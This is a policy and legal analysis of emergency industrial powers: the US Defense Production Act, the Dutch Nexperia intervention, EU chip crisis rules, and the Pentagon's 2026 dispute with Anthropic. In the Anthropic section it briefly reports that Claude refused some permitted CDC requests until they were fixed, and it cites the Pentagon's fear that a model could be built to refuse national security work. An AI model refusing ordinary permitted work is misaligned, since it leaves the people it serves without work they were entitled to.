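The Energy Department has long held Title I powers over energy. An executive order in March 2026 extended its authority to allocate contracts directly, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Trump's DPA Play*. In September President Trump also gave the Interior Department independent authority over energy and set up a process for settling disputes between the two departments, according to Mondaq. That order does not mention Sable, issue any permit or claim to override state law. But Interior manages federal oil and gas leases, including those offshore, so it can now use the Act on companies that already need its permission to drill.

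The Department of the Interior's *Interior Priorities and Allocation System* (2026) took effect on 4 December 2026 as an interim final rule, so it applies while the public has 60 days to comment. It largely copies the Energy Department's rules, with one part for the findings under subsection (c) and another for rated orders, special assistance and allocations. Interior says the new powers will help it "support and direct development" of federal energy resources, which suggests that it may use them for more than reordering contracts. If Congress lets the Defense Production Act lapse on 11 December, Interior will lose the power to place new orders under subsection (a) but keep the energy power in subsection (c).

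## Chips in Europe: the Nexperia order and the EU's crisis rules

In September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 law to stop the chipmaker Nexperia from moving technology, money and production out of Europe. China responded within days by restricting exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, and carmakers in Europe and Asia ran short of parts. The European Union had passed a crisis law for chips two years earlier but did not use it.

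### A chipmaker split between two continents

Nexperia is based in Nijmegen and grew out of Philips's chip business. Chinese investors bought it in 2017, and the Chinese electronics group Wingtech acquired a majority in December 2019. Nexperia makes "legacy" chips, which are simple, cheap parts built with older processes. Volkswagen and other carmakers use around 2,000 of them in each vehicle, according to Techzine's *Nexperia live blog*.

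*Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), a letter to parliament from the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, describes Nexperia's two stages of production. Factories mainly in Germany and Britain make silicon wafers, thin discs that each carry many chips. Nexperia then ships the wafers to China, Malaysia and the Philippines, where other plants cut them up, package the chips and test them. Customers cannot use the chips until both stages are complete.

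### What the 1952 Act allows

The Goods Availability Act lets a minister give orders about goods that the country might need in an emergency. Staatsblad's *Wet van 10 Juli 1952* (1952), the Act as first passed, defines goods as property of any kind, movable or not, tangible or not. A minister can order whoever holds them to:

- leave them unchanged, in the same place and the same use, unless the minister permits otherwise in writing;
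- make particular changes to them;
- refrain from consuming or processing them without permission;
- keep them in good repair.

An order also binds later owners and can require action outside the Netherlands. The 1952 text set a maximum penalty of two years in prison or a fine of 100,000 guilders for deliberate disobedience. It also let the minister reverse a breach at the offender's expense, using the offender's own staff. The state has to compensate holders for damage an order causes, and a commission sets the amount if the two sides can't agree.

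The Nexperia order used the power to forbid changes. This preserves the means of making goods but, unlike a priority order, an allocation or a requisition, it doesn't get the state any goods or determine which customers receive them.

The test for using the Act is loose. In 1952 it covered war, the threat of war and related circumstances, while the current text refers to preparing for "emergencies". In *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*, Verouden, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025) asked the economics minister, Vincent Karremans, which emergency he had in mind. He replied that a serious threat to economic security could count, and that the emergency had to be imaginable but did not have to be in sight. He cited the supply disruptions of the Covid-19 pandemic as an example of the harm he feared.

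Almost any important factory would meet that test, so in practice the minister is limited by the owner's right to object, the duty to pay compensation and the government's own reluctance. According to the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act (Wbg), 6th of November 2025* (2025), no minister had invoked the Act since 1952.

### The order and the reasons for it

*Beantwoording verzoek over tijdslijn* (Karremans, 2025) dates the first warnings to 18 September 2025. The ministry heard that money, technology and patents were moving to a foreign company controlled by Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who also founded Wingtech. There were advanced plans to close or shrink the European factories and laboratories once enough had moved. Karremans decided in principle on 25 September and issued the order on 30 September.

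The order barred Nexperia for one year from changing its assets, intellectual property, operations or staff, according to *Government intervention*, a note by the Dutch law firm Loyens & Loeff. The government said the minister could block or reverse decisions that might harm the company, its future in Europe or the supply chain. Ordinary production and exports were to continue.

Karremans could veto important decisions at Nexperia, but he could not appoint managers or tell the factories what to make. He described the state's role as that of a supervisor and said the press was wrong to report that the Netherlands had seized control of the company.

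A court ordered the change of management. On 1 October several Nexperia directors asked the Enterprise Chamber, the division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles disputes over how companies are run, to investigate the firm. Within days the court suspended Zhang, appointed a director with a deciding vote and placed all but one of the shares under an administrator. The government insisted that this case was legally separate from the order, although it joined the proceedings and supported the directors' requests.

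Wingtech filed an objection on 21 October and expanded it in November. Its lawyers called the order disproportionate and a "deprivation of property" without a legal basis, according to Techzine, which cites Reuters. Wingtech also alleges discrimination against Chinese investors. In January 2026 it was seeking up to $8 billion from the Netherlands in international arbitration under an investment treaty between the Netherlands and China.

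Under the order, the owner couldn't move a machine, license a patent or dismiss a manager without a minister's consent. That took away much of what ownership normally allows, even though no title was transferred. Wingtech's argument is weaker because the order lasted only 50 days and left the profits alone. The court measures have hurt Wingtech far more, and they depend on findings about how Zhang ran the company.

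The American role is also in dispute. Washington put Wingtech on a trade blacklist in December 2024 and extended such restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies at the end of September 2025. In a December 2025 debate, recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Beleid en keuzes van de minister van EZ omtrent Nexperia*, the MP Pieter Grinwis asked whether the order was connected with the September rule. Another MP, Laurens Dassen, said the Americans had warned in June that Zhang had no future at the company. Karremans denied any American pressure.

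The American blacklist probably mattered because it gave Zhang a reason to move the business to China. When the Enterprise Chamber ordered a full investigation in February 2026, it found indications that Zhang, Nexperia's director, had changed strategy "under the threat of upcoming sanctions", according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*. If so, the Dutch order was partly a response to the effects of American trade policy.

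### Why protected factories did not mean chips

On 4 October China began requiring a licence for deliveries from Nexperia's Chinese sites. Licences were slow and uncertain, and some customers had to stop production. Honda stopped making some of its cars. In early November the European carmakers' association said some of its members had only a few days' supply.

The order could not counter this. Karremans later explained that the order worked through the head office's control over its foreign subsidiaries (Karremans 2025, *Beantwoording vragen over de situatie omtrent de ingreep bij Nexperia*). That control failed in October, when the Chinese arm started selling only within China and only in yuan, and Wingtech reportedly told staff to ignore instructions from the Netherlands. On 26 October the Dutch side stopped sending wafers to the Chinese plant, saying the plant had not kept to the agreed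 payment terms.

Suppose European factories make wafers for 100 million chips a week. Chinese plants package 70 million of them, and plants in Malaysia and the Philippines package the rest. If China bans exports from its plants, customers elsewhere get 30 million chips a week. Neither state protection of the wafer factories nor a priority order to them would raise that number. Supply recovers only when China lifts the ban or companies build more packaging lines elsewhere.

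The United States and China announced an agreement on resuming exports on 1 November, and China then began to grant exemptions. Karremans suspended the order on 19 November, citing China's permits, the court measures and the lack of any sign that Nexperia was continuing the transfers. Nexperia still has to tell the ministry when it moves equipment or knowledge between sites.

The split within Nexperia continued after the order was suspended. On 28 November the company warned that customers in several industries were close to stopping production because its Chinese units still refused to cooperate. China's commerce ministry kept demanding that the Netherlands correct its "mistake", since the court measures remained in force. Karremans told parliament in December that the cabinet was keeping the order in reserve because a court protects a company's interests, which may differ from the public's.

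### The courts and the broken company

Wingtech and Nexperia have since sued each other, and courts in the two countries have issued conflicting orders.

| Claim | What the claimant wants | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nexperia directors, in Amsterdam | An inquiry into how the company was run | Under investigation since February |
| Wingtech against Nexperia and its managers, in Dongguan | 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) and the return of control | The court has frozen 2.14 billion yuan of assets |
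| Wingtech against the Dutch state | Up to $8 billion under the investment treaty | No award |
| Nexperia against Wingtech and three others | $2 billion | Reported in November |

The freeze covers shares in Nexperia's Chinese businesses until August 2029 (The Standard, *Chinese court freezes 2.14 bln yuan of Nexperia assets in Wingtech case*, 2026). In its own lawsuit, Nexperia claims that the defendants built a competing supply chain in China (Li, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, 2026).

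On 11 November 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to stop obstructing Nexperia's business and to withdraw two of its claims in Dongguan. In one, Wingtech had asked to receive all the shares in Nexperia free of charge if the Dutch investigation went ahead. Most breaches carry a fine of €5 million per violation or per day, up to €300 million in total, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Wingtech says it will appeal and that the ruling has no legal effect in China.

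The same ruling lets the court-appointed officials look for outside investors. Wingtech says the officials proposed that it keep the Chinese companies while new investors take control of the rest. It rejected the proposal as "expropriation". The officials deny preparing to sell a majority stake or divide the company. They argue that returning control to Wingtech would expose Nexperia to export controls in several countries.

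Both sides have lost a lot of money. Wingtech's revenue fell by 93 percent in the first nine months of 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). Nexperia recorded one-off losses of $1.18 billion for 2025 after losing control of five Chinese subsidiaries, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026). The carmakers had no claim under the Goods Availability Act because it compensates only those who hold the goods, and they, like Omnia in 1917, were still waiting for delivery.

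### Did the order secure supply?

In the short run, the order disrupted the supply it was meant to protect. Karremans himself wrote that it led to the Chinese countermeasure, which caused problems in supply chains around the world. The MP Ouafa Oualhadj called it ironic that production had faltered after the intervention. The government had considered China's likely reaction and informed Beijing almost at once, but China still imposed its export ban.

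Karremans defended the order on the grounds that Europe was about to lose its last capacity for this type of chip and would then have depended wholly on other countries. The evidence for the threat is fairly good. The Dutch newspaper NRC reported plans to transfer about 500 patent families to China, and the Enterprise Chamber upheld its measures in February after hearing both sides. A shortage of a few weeks might be worth accepting to keep the factories.

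It is harder to show that the order, rather than the court, kept them. The court suspended Zhang within two days and took away the shareholder's vote, and its measures still apply a year after the order ended. Karremans could not have known on 30 September that the directors would win, and he was told to expect losses within days. But several MPs asked why he kept the order for seven weeks after the suspension, when it had little left to prevent and China was citing it as a grievance. His answer about the public interest is sound in principle, but he never gave an example of a harmful decision the court's appointees might have allowed.

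Dropping the order sooner might not have ended the ban either. China imposed the ban after both the order and the first suspension of Zhang, and it kept objecting to the court measures once the order was gone. The court case alone could have brought some retaliation.

The greater harm may be the end of an arrangement that Karremans had wanted to keep, in which Europe made wafers and Asia packaged them. He said that this mutual dependence made supply safer. Each side has since been replacing what the other supplied. Nexperia is adding packaging capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines and with contractors. The head of Nexperia China says that it began mass production on its own larger wafers less than 11 months after the wafer cut-off, according to *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (Zhang, 2026) in the state-owned China Daily. That claim is hard to check,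 but it is consistent with the small batches that the company reported in March.

Nexperia without its Chinese units is recovering. Its revenue rose 9.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026 to $389 million, according to Nieuws.nl's *Nexperia ziet omzet verder groeien na breuk met Chinese tak*. At that rate, annual revenue would be about $1.6 billion, compared with $2.04 billion in 2025, which included nine months of the Chinese business. Europe has kept its wafer factories, and will probably have a smaller, more expensive supply of these chips that is harder for China to interrupt.

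### The EU Chips Act's crisis stage

The Netherlands acted alone, but the EU already had crisis rules for chips in its Chips Act, adopted in 2023 after the global chip shortage of 2021. Most of the Act is about subsidies and research. The crisis rules let the European Commission, the EU's executive, issue a version of the American rated order.

The Commission cannot use its crisis powers until the Council, where national governments vote, has declared a crisis stage on the Commission's proposal. The Council can do this only if serious disruption causes significant shortages of chips or their inputs, and those shortages keep critical sectors from getting, repairing or maintaining essential products. Critical sectors include energy, transport, health, water, food, digital infrastructure and defence. A crisis stage lasts up to 12 months, and the Council can extend it.

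The Commission can then require firms in the chip supply chain to report what they can make, how much capacity they have and what is disrupting them. It can also buy chips on behalf of member states, and it can issue priority-rated orders. These apply to three groups of firms:

- plants that hold a special status under the Act, which brings faster permits and other help;
- firms that agreed to accept such orders when they received public money;
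- firms in the EU that have to obey another country's priority orders, if this seriously affects critical sectors in Europe.

An American supplier has to accept a rated order because it sells the product. The EU mostly can't impose priority orders on a chipmaker that has taken no public help, unless a foreign government has given the chipmaker an order first. That exception exists largely because of laws like the Defense Production Act. If Washington ordered a chipmaker's European plant to put American customers first, Brussels could respond with its own order.

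The firm must put the order ahead of its other obligations, and the price must be fair and reasonable. The firm can ask the Commission to reconsider if it lacks the capability or capacity to fill the order even when giving it preference, or if the order would be an unreasonable economic burden and cause particular hardship. A firm that complies owes its other customers no damages for breach of contract under the law of any EU country, as long as the breach was strictly necessary. This protection is narrower than the American one, which also covers losses that result "indirectly" from compliance. It also doesn't cover contracts under non-EU law, so a displaced customer with a contract under Taiwanese or New York law might still sue.

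A firm can be fined up to €300,000 for giving wrong or missing information. If it fails to prioritise an order, it can be fined up to 1.5 percent of its average daily turnover for each working day that the failure continues. For a chipmaker with sales of €2 billion a year, that is about €82,000 a day, which is a small fraction of what the Amsterdam court threatened to charge Wingtech but far more than the maximum American fine.

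The Council has apparently never declared a crisis stage, and doing so might have achieved little in the Nexperia shortage. The list of critical sectors includes transport but not carmaking, so officials would have had to argue that missing parts threatened ambulances, power grids or something similar. Germany had excluded Nexperia from subsidy programmes, the main route by which firms become subject to priority orders. An order would also have reached wafer factories in Germany, but the chips were stuck in China. The Commission has no power over foreign subsidiaries, just as the Pentagon has none over Japanese suppliers.

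Chipmakers had objected to the orders during drafting for practical reasons. A wafer spends months in a factory, and a plant that makes power switches can't start making processors on demand. An urgent batch also delays others that are already part-finished. These objections are stronger for chips than for steel plate or masks, where one mill can often replace another.

The final law met some of the concerns. The Commission had proposed to declare the crisis itself, but governments gave that decision to the Council. Firms can seek review of an order if they lack capacity, so an order can change the sequence of their work but can't require more than they are able to produce. The law still lets the Commission compel firms, probably because this power applies mainly to those that accepted the obligation in exchange for public help.

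The Commission has been preparing a revision, Chips Act 2.0. The Dutch government lists it among its measures to prevent similar disruptions, along with support for strategic companies and stronger supply chains. The Nexperia case suggests that packaging capacity in friendly countries and stocks of cheap chips would matter more than a wider power to prioritise orders. A carmaker could hold several months' supply of a part that costs a few cents, and that stock would have carried it through the autumn of 2025 without any government order.

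### The law for everything else

The Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act is a broader EU law, adopted in 2024 and applicable since 29 May 2026. It was a response to the first months of the pandemic, when EU countries closed borders and held on to goods meant for their neighbours, as France did with masks. Its main purpose is to keep goods, services and workers moving across the EU in a crisis.

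It has two stages beyond ordinary planning. In vigilance mode, which the Council can activate for six months when a crisis threatens, governments monitor the supply of critical goods and services. Emergency mode lasts up to six months at a time. It restricts what governments can do at their borders and lets the Commission ask firms for information and send them priority-rated requests.

The Commission can request that a firm make or deliver crisis-relevant goods ahead of its other work, but the firm can decline if it gives reasons. If the firm accepts, the request takes precedence over its other contracts.

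The Commission's 2022 proposal, then called the Single Market Emergency Instrument, would have given it stronger powers. If a firm refused an invitation, the Commission could have issued a formal decision that the firm had to obey or justify ignoring, backed by fines. It could also have pushed governments to build up strategic reserves. Business federations objected that officials in Brussels would be rearranging production they did not understand, that forced disclosure would expose trade secrets, and that firms would break contracts with customers outside Europe. Several governments, particularly in northern Europe, shared their doubts. The final version dropped the reserves and replaced the binding decision with a request.

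A request can help even if a firm is free to refuse it. As in several of the American cases, a willing supplier may mainly need protection from other customers' claims, and accepting a request under the EU law gives it some. A request will do little when a supplier expects to earn more elsewhere. EU requests also lack the threat that made informal requests effective in the Vietnam War, because suppliers know that no order will follow a refusal.

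This law largely excludes chips, which are covered by the Chips Act, and medicines, medical devices and energy products, which have their own rules. Its provisions on free movement are the main exception. A finished server is a different product from the chips inside it, so the Commission could arguably ask a manufacturer to deliver servers to hospitals first. How the law applies to digital services is less clear. It covers services for monitoring and free movement, but priority-rated requests are for the production or supply of goods. A cloud provider that rents out computing time supplies a service, and neither this law nor the Chips Act gives the Commission an obvious way to put one of the provider's customers ahead of another.

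## The Defense Production Act and AI companies, 2023 to 2026

The American government first used the Defense Production Act on AI developers in 2023, when it required them to report what they were building. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act to make one developer, Anthropic, supply its model on the military's terms. That November, Pentagon leaders reportedly discussed using the Act to influence who ran Nvidia. Officials issued no order in either 2026 episode, so no court has decided whether Title I lets the government change what an AI company sells or on what terms.

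### The reporting rule of 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that trained very large models or owned very large computing clusters. It measured size in operations, meaning single additions or multiplications, and set these thresholds until the department wrote its own:

- 10²⁶ operations to train a model;
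- 10²³ operations if the training data were mainly biological sequences, such as DNA;
- for a cluster in one data centre with very fast internal connections, a capacity of 10²⁰ operations a second.

An AI chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach the first threshold. Ten thousand such chips at full speed would take 116 days. A cluster at the third threshold, equivalent to 100,000 of these chips, could train a reportable model in 12 days.

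Developers had to report their training plans, their safety test results, and how they protected the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Cluster owners had to report location and size. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026) that the legal basis was the information power in Title VII, the Act's general provisions. That power lets the President gather the information he needs to administer the Act, including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. The requirements did not force companies to sell anything or delay a customer's order.

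Critics objected that the reporting requirement used a procurement law to regulate AI companies. The reports were not tied to any purchase, shortage or priority order, and Congress had passed no law on AI safety testing. The government answered that the Act's power to collect information requires none of those things. That argument is fairly strong for a survey of who owns large computing clusters, which resembles the industry studies the Act mentions, but weaker for a continuing duty to hand over test results.

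No court ruled on whether the reporting requirement was legal. No developer sued, probably because filing a report costs far less than a lawsuit against the government. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The Act did not require later presidents to keep collecting the reports.

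### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic makes the Claude models, which American defence and intelligence agencies have used since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists the undisputed facts. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The military's terms of use were looser than ordinary customers' and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations, but they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

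That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The Pentagon argued that the law sets the limits on military operations and that a supplier should not add its own. According to AP, it also said it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance or for weapons that operate without human involvement, so the disagreement was largely about who sets the limits. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the negotiations, said Anthropic had suggested that officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. A commander could reasonably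 find that unacceptable, although the court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to comply.

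### Can Title I change a product or its terms?

A priority order for Claude as Anthropic already sells it would raise few legal problems. If the Pentagon and a bank both send requests to an overloaded system, the order can put the Pentagon's requests first. Rozenshtein notes that agencies regularly place priority orders for software and IT services. But the Pentagon already had access to Claude, and priority would not have removed either restriction from its contract.

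Removing the restrictions from the contract is a harder case. The government could argue that the product stays the same, since only the contract changes and not the model's weights or abilities. It could also rely on the allocation power, which lets the President allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Anthropic could reply that it sells a service with limits on its use and offers it to nobody without them.

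Most lawyers who commented publicly doubted the government's case, and none defended it outright. Rozenshtein came closest, writing that the broad allocation language arguably favours the government on contract terms. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, whom he quotes, thought neither side's argument "a slam dunk". Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, expected the government to lose. He called such an order "very out of bounds under the text of the law" in AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026), and said nobody had ever used the Act to dictate a company's terms of service. Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), of the law firm Jones Walker, described the threat as an attempt to make a company redesign its product's safety architecture.

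Anthropic's best grounds for refusing a rated order came from the Commerce Department's regulation, which lets a supplier insist on its regular terms of sale. The Pentagon wanted terms that no customer had. Hegseth could have had a rated order placed on his own authority, but only Commerce could have directed Anthropic to accept those terms.

Another weakness of the allocation argument is that conditions on an allocation normally govern how users share something scarce, and Claude was not in short supply. The Energy Department faced the same difficulty two weeks later, when it ordered Sable to "allocate" space in a pipeline that was mostly empty. The Ninth Circuit, which is hearing that case, also covers California, where Anthropic is based. If the court accepts the broad reading of allocation in that case, a future order about an AI company's terms would be easier to defend.

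The Pentagon might also have demanded a retrained model. Some of Claude's limits come from training, so it can refuse requests that a contract allows. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

Here the government would have to show that the Act covers products a company does not make. James Baker, a former chief judge of the appeals court for the armed forces, notes that the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security think it does. Baker thinks Congress would have needed to say so clearly. The Supreme Court has recently taken a similar approach to other statutes. Under its major questions doctrine, it expects clear wording before it accepts that an old law grants a vast new power, and it relied on that doctrine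 when it struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. The government's best textual argument is that the Act defines services to include developing critical technology.

The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one such request because Congress had chosen not to grant that authority. The Pentagon would have a stronger case because the Defense Production Act expressly allows compulsion, whereas the FBI relied on a general statute about court orders. But the Pentagon would also face a free speech argument. If choosing how a model responds is an editorial decision, as some lawyers think, forced retraining makes a company express views it rejects. The Supreme Court has treated some algorithmic curation as protected speech without deciding how far that protection extends.

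An order to retrain a model could also fail in practice, because the priority power does not cover employment contracts. The government could order the company to produce a new model but could not stop its engineers from resigning.

On the present text, then, retraining is probably beyond Title I, while a change of contract terms could go either way.

### Why the threat of an order was weak

Bayer cut its antibiotic price in 2001 because it could have lost the whole sale by refusing. Anthropic's situation was different because an order under the Act would have required it to do exactly what Hegseth was asking it to agree to.

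Suppose Anthropic rates the harm of supplying Claude without the two restrictions at 100. Agreeing would cause the full 100. If it refuses, and there is a 50 percent chance of an order and a 50 percent chance that a court would block it, the expected harm is 25, plus legal fees. Even if an order were certain to be issued and upheld, refusing would leave the company little worse off than agreeing. The order would also shield it from liability and let it tell its staff and customers that it had no choice. Bullock expected Anthropic to comply under protest and immediately ask a court to suspend the order.

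The supply chain designation threatened a separate loss. Anthropic later estimated that the designation and related bans could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", many times the value of the Pentagon agreement. The government could also impose them without the company's cooperation, whereas an order to supply an AI service works badly if the supplier is unwilling.

Officials seem to have reached a similar view. On 26 February Amodei published a statement refusing the terms. The same day the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, warned that the department would end the partnership and designate the company a supply chain risk, without mentioning the Act. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors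 from any commercial activity with the company. He signed the formal determination on 3 March.

One element of compulsion remained, as Trump warned of "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was unhelpful during the phase-out. Amodei had already repeatedly offered to help with a transition.

The designation was a credible threat, but it did not produce an agreement. Anthropic presumably valued the two restrictions highly, expected the courts to reverse the penalty, or both.

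Other AI companies accepted the Pentagon's terms. According to Rozenshtein, several had reportedly done so for unclassified work before the February deadline, and Elon Musk's xAI had done so for classified work as well. OpenAI announced a deal within hours of the ban on Anthropic, and the Pentagon made further agreements with AI companies in May 2026. The timing is poor evidence that the threat caused these agreements, since some of the companies had agreed before Hegseth met Amodei. All of them also had a commercial reason to take business from a departing rival. The treatment of Anthropic may have made them less inclined to ask for restrictions, though nobody has shown this.

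### The lawsuits

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two supply chain laws. Neither case is directly about the Defense Production Act.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Military procurement law, first passed in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who decided | District judge Rita Lin | Three judges of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |
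| Ruling | 27 August 2026, largely for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon by two votes to one |
| Next step | In August the government's appeal against an earlier injunction was on hold until the Washington ruling | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October |

Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had denied the company a fair hearing. She also found that the designation broke the 2010 law's own rules. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act weakened the government's case, because he had implied that the company was essential to national security a few days before calling it a danger. An email from Michael to Amodei on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, also weakened the case, because it said the two sides were "very close" to a deal. By April agencies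 were discussing the use of Mythos, Anthropic's new model, with the company's cooperation.

The two threats are less contradictory than they look, because the military may need a tool and still worry that its maker could withdraw or limit it. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* summarises a version of this argument from the America First Policy Institute's brief for the government, which holds that a vendor's power to put conditions on critical technology creates an operational risk even if the vendor intends no sabotage. The argument explains why the Pentagon might want to compel or replace a supplier, but not a ban on contractors buying from Anthropic for non-military work.

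The majority in Washington accepted much of that reasoning. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national security work. He thought the legal test depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions because the two cases depended on different laws. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the 2018 law does not treat a contractor's open and honest enforcement of restrictions as a supply chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

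This ruling creates an awkward choice for Anthropic if the government issues a Title I order. In the designation cases, Anthropic benefits from describing the two restrictions as contract terms that it has no technical means of enforcing, but against a Title I order it would benefit from describing them as part of the product, because the government could then less easily argue that it was only changing the contract.

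For now the Pentagon may keep removing Claude from its systems and may forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. Other agencies may use it. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request for a rehearing, arguing that the ruling would discourage AI developers from adopting safeguards (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The full court had not decided on the request by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings for the executive.

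### Nvidia's chief executive

Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia on 12 November 2026, and the board reinstated him on 23 November. The Washington Post then reported, citing three unnamed people, that Hegseth, his deputy Steve Feinberg and others had discussed using the Defense Production Act as leverage to bring him back. They reportedly argued that Nvidia was critical to national security. One of the three sources, a Trump administration official, said the Act could "force Nvidia to shift more of its production to military projects". Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act* summarizes the Post's report.

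A Pentagon official, also unnamed, said that the conversations "never happened" and that neither Hegseth nor his deputies had made such a proposal. A person familiar with the board's thinking said the directors did not see the talks as a threat. The Post could not establish whether the idea had reached Nvidia or Trump.

The Act doesn't let the government choose a company's chief executive, but the reported plan would have used the priority power to do so. Bill Greenwalt of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, said the Act does not support tying Nvidia up in government contracts and that export controls would work better, according to Free Press Journal's *Pete Hegseth, Pentagon Officials Discussed Using Wartime Law To Pressure Nvidia Board*.

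A priority order would also have been a poor way to hurt Nvidia. Suppose the company sells 100,000 AI chips a month at $30,000 each, and the Pentagon places a rated order for 20,000. The Pentagon must pay the usual price, $600 million, so Nvidia's monthly revenue stays at $3 billion. Nvidia might have to change its production plans, and its relations with the cloud companies expecting those chips would suffer, but most of the harm would fall on those companies, which would have to wait.

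An allocation could do more harm. If the Commerce Department made Nvidia reserve 20,000 chips a month for rated orders that never came, the company would lose up to $600 million in sales each month until it could release them. But an allocation designed to change a board's mind would have trouble meeting the conditions in the department's regulation. Officials would also have had to explain why the need for chips disappeared as soon as Huang returned. Lin's ruling in August had shown that a judge may compare the government's stated reasons with what officials said and did at the time.

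The idea could have worked as a threat only if Nvidia's directors knew of it before they voted, and the government had other ways to influence them. Trump said he had spoken to the board himself, and Nvidia said the directors had relied on input from senior levels of government in concluding that Huang's return posed no national security risk. The accounts of the Pentagon's discussions come from unnamed people on both sides, so the public evidence is not enough to establish whether the discussions took place.

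## How a priority order for AI chips would work

If the Pentagon placed a rated order for AI chips, the company that designs and sells them would have to serve the Pentagon first. But most factories that make the chips are in Taiwan and South Korea, where an American rating has no legal force. The order could move the government to the front of the queue within weeks but would add few chips, if any.

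### From the Pentagon to the designer

Suppose the Defense Department wants 20,000 AI chips for its own data centre. It can rate orders for its approved programmes, and AI hardware would probably fall under code A7, which covers electronic and communications equipment. The department would mark the order DO-A7 and include a delivery date and a signature.

The government would probably order finished servers from a firm such as Dell, because governments seldom buy chips on their own. Dell would have to accept the order and pass the order's priority rating on to Nvidia for the chips inside. Nvidia could not refuse on the grounds that it had already promised its whole output to cloud companies. At most, it could offer a later delivery date.

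A contractor cannot pass on the rating as easily when it wants the chips for its own use. If the Pentagon hires an AI developer to train a model, the training chips stay in the developer's data centre and do not become part of the product. Under the priorities regulation, the developer would have to ask for special authority before rating its chip order.

If Congress lets the Defense Production Act lapse on 11 December 2026, the department could still use section 18 of the Selective Service Act to order chips meant only for the armed forces.

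### Where the chips come from

TSMC prints many copies of Nvidia's processor on each silicon wafer. Each processor needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor so it can fetch a model's numbers quickly. A packaging plant joins the processor and memory on a single base, and a server maker adds power, cooling and network connections.

| Stage | Where it mostly happens | Where an American rating applies |
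|---|---|---|
| Design and sale | California | Throughout |
| Fabrication | TSMC's plants in Taiwan, with some work in Arizona | Arizona |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea; Micron, an American firm, largely in Taiwan and Japan | Micron's American business, but not the foreign plants |
| Packaging | Taiwan | Nowhere, for work done in Taiwan |
| Server assembly | Taiwan, Mexico and the United States | The American plants |

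A rated order from Nvidia would make TSMC's Arizona plant run Nvidia's wafers ahead of those for customers such as Apple. The benefit would be limited because the wafers could still wait their turn in Taiwan, where TSMC has been sending AI wafers from Arizona for packaging. The American packaging plants that could take over this step are not due until later in the decade.

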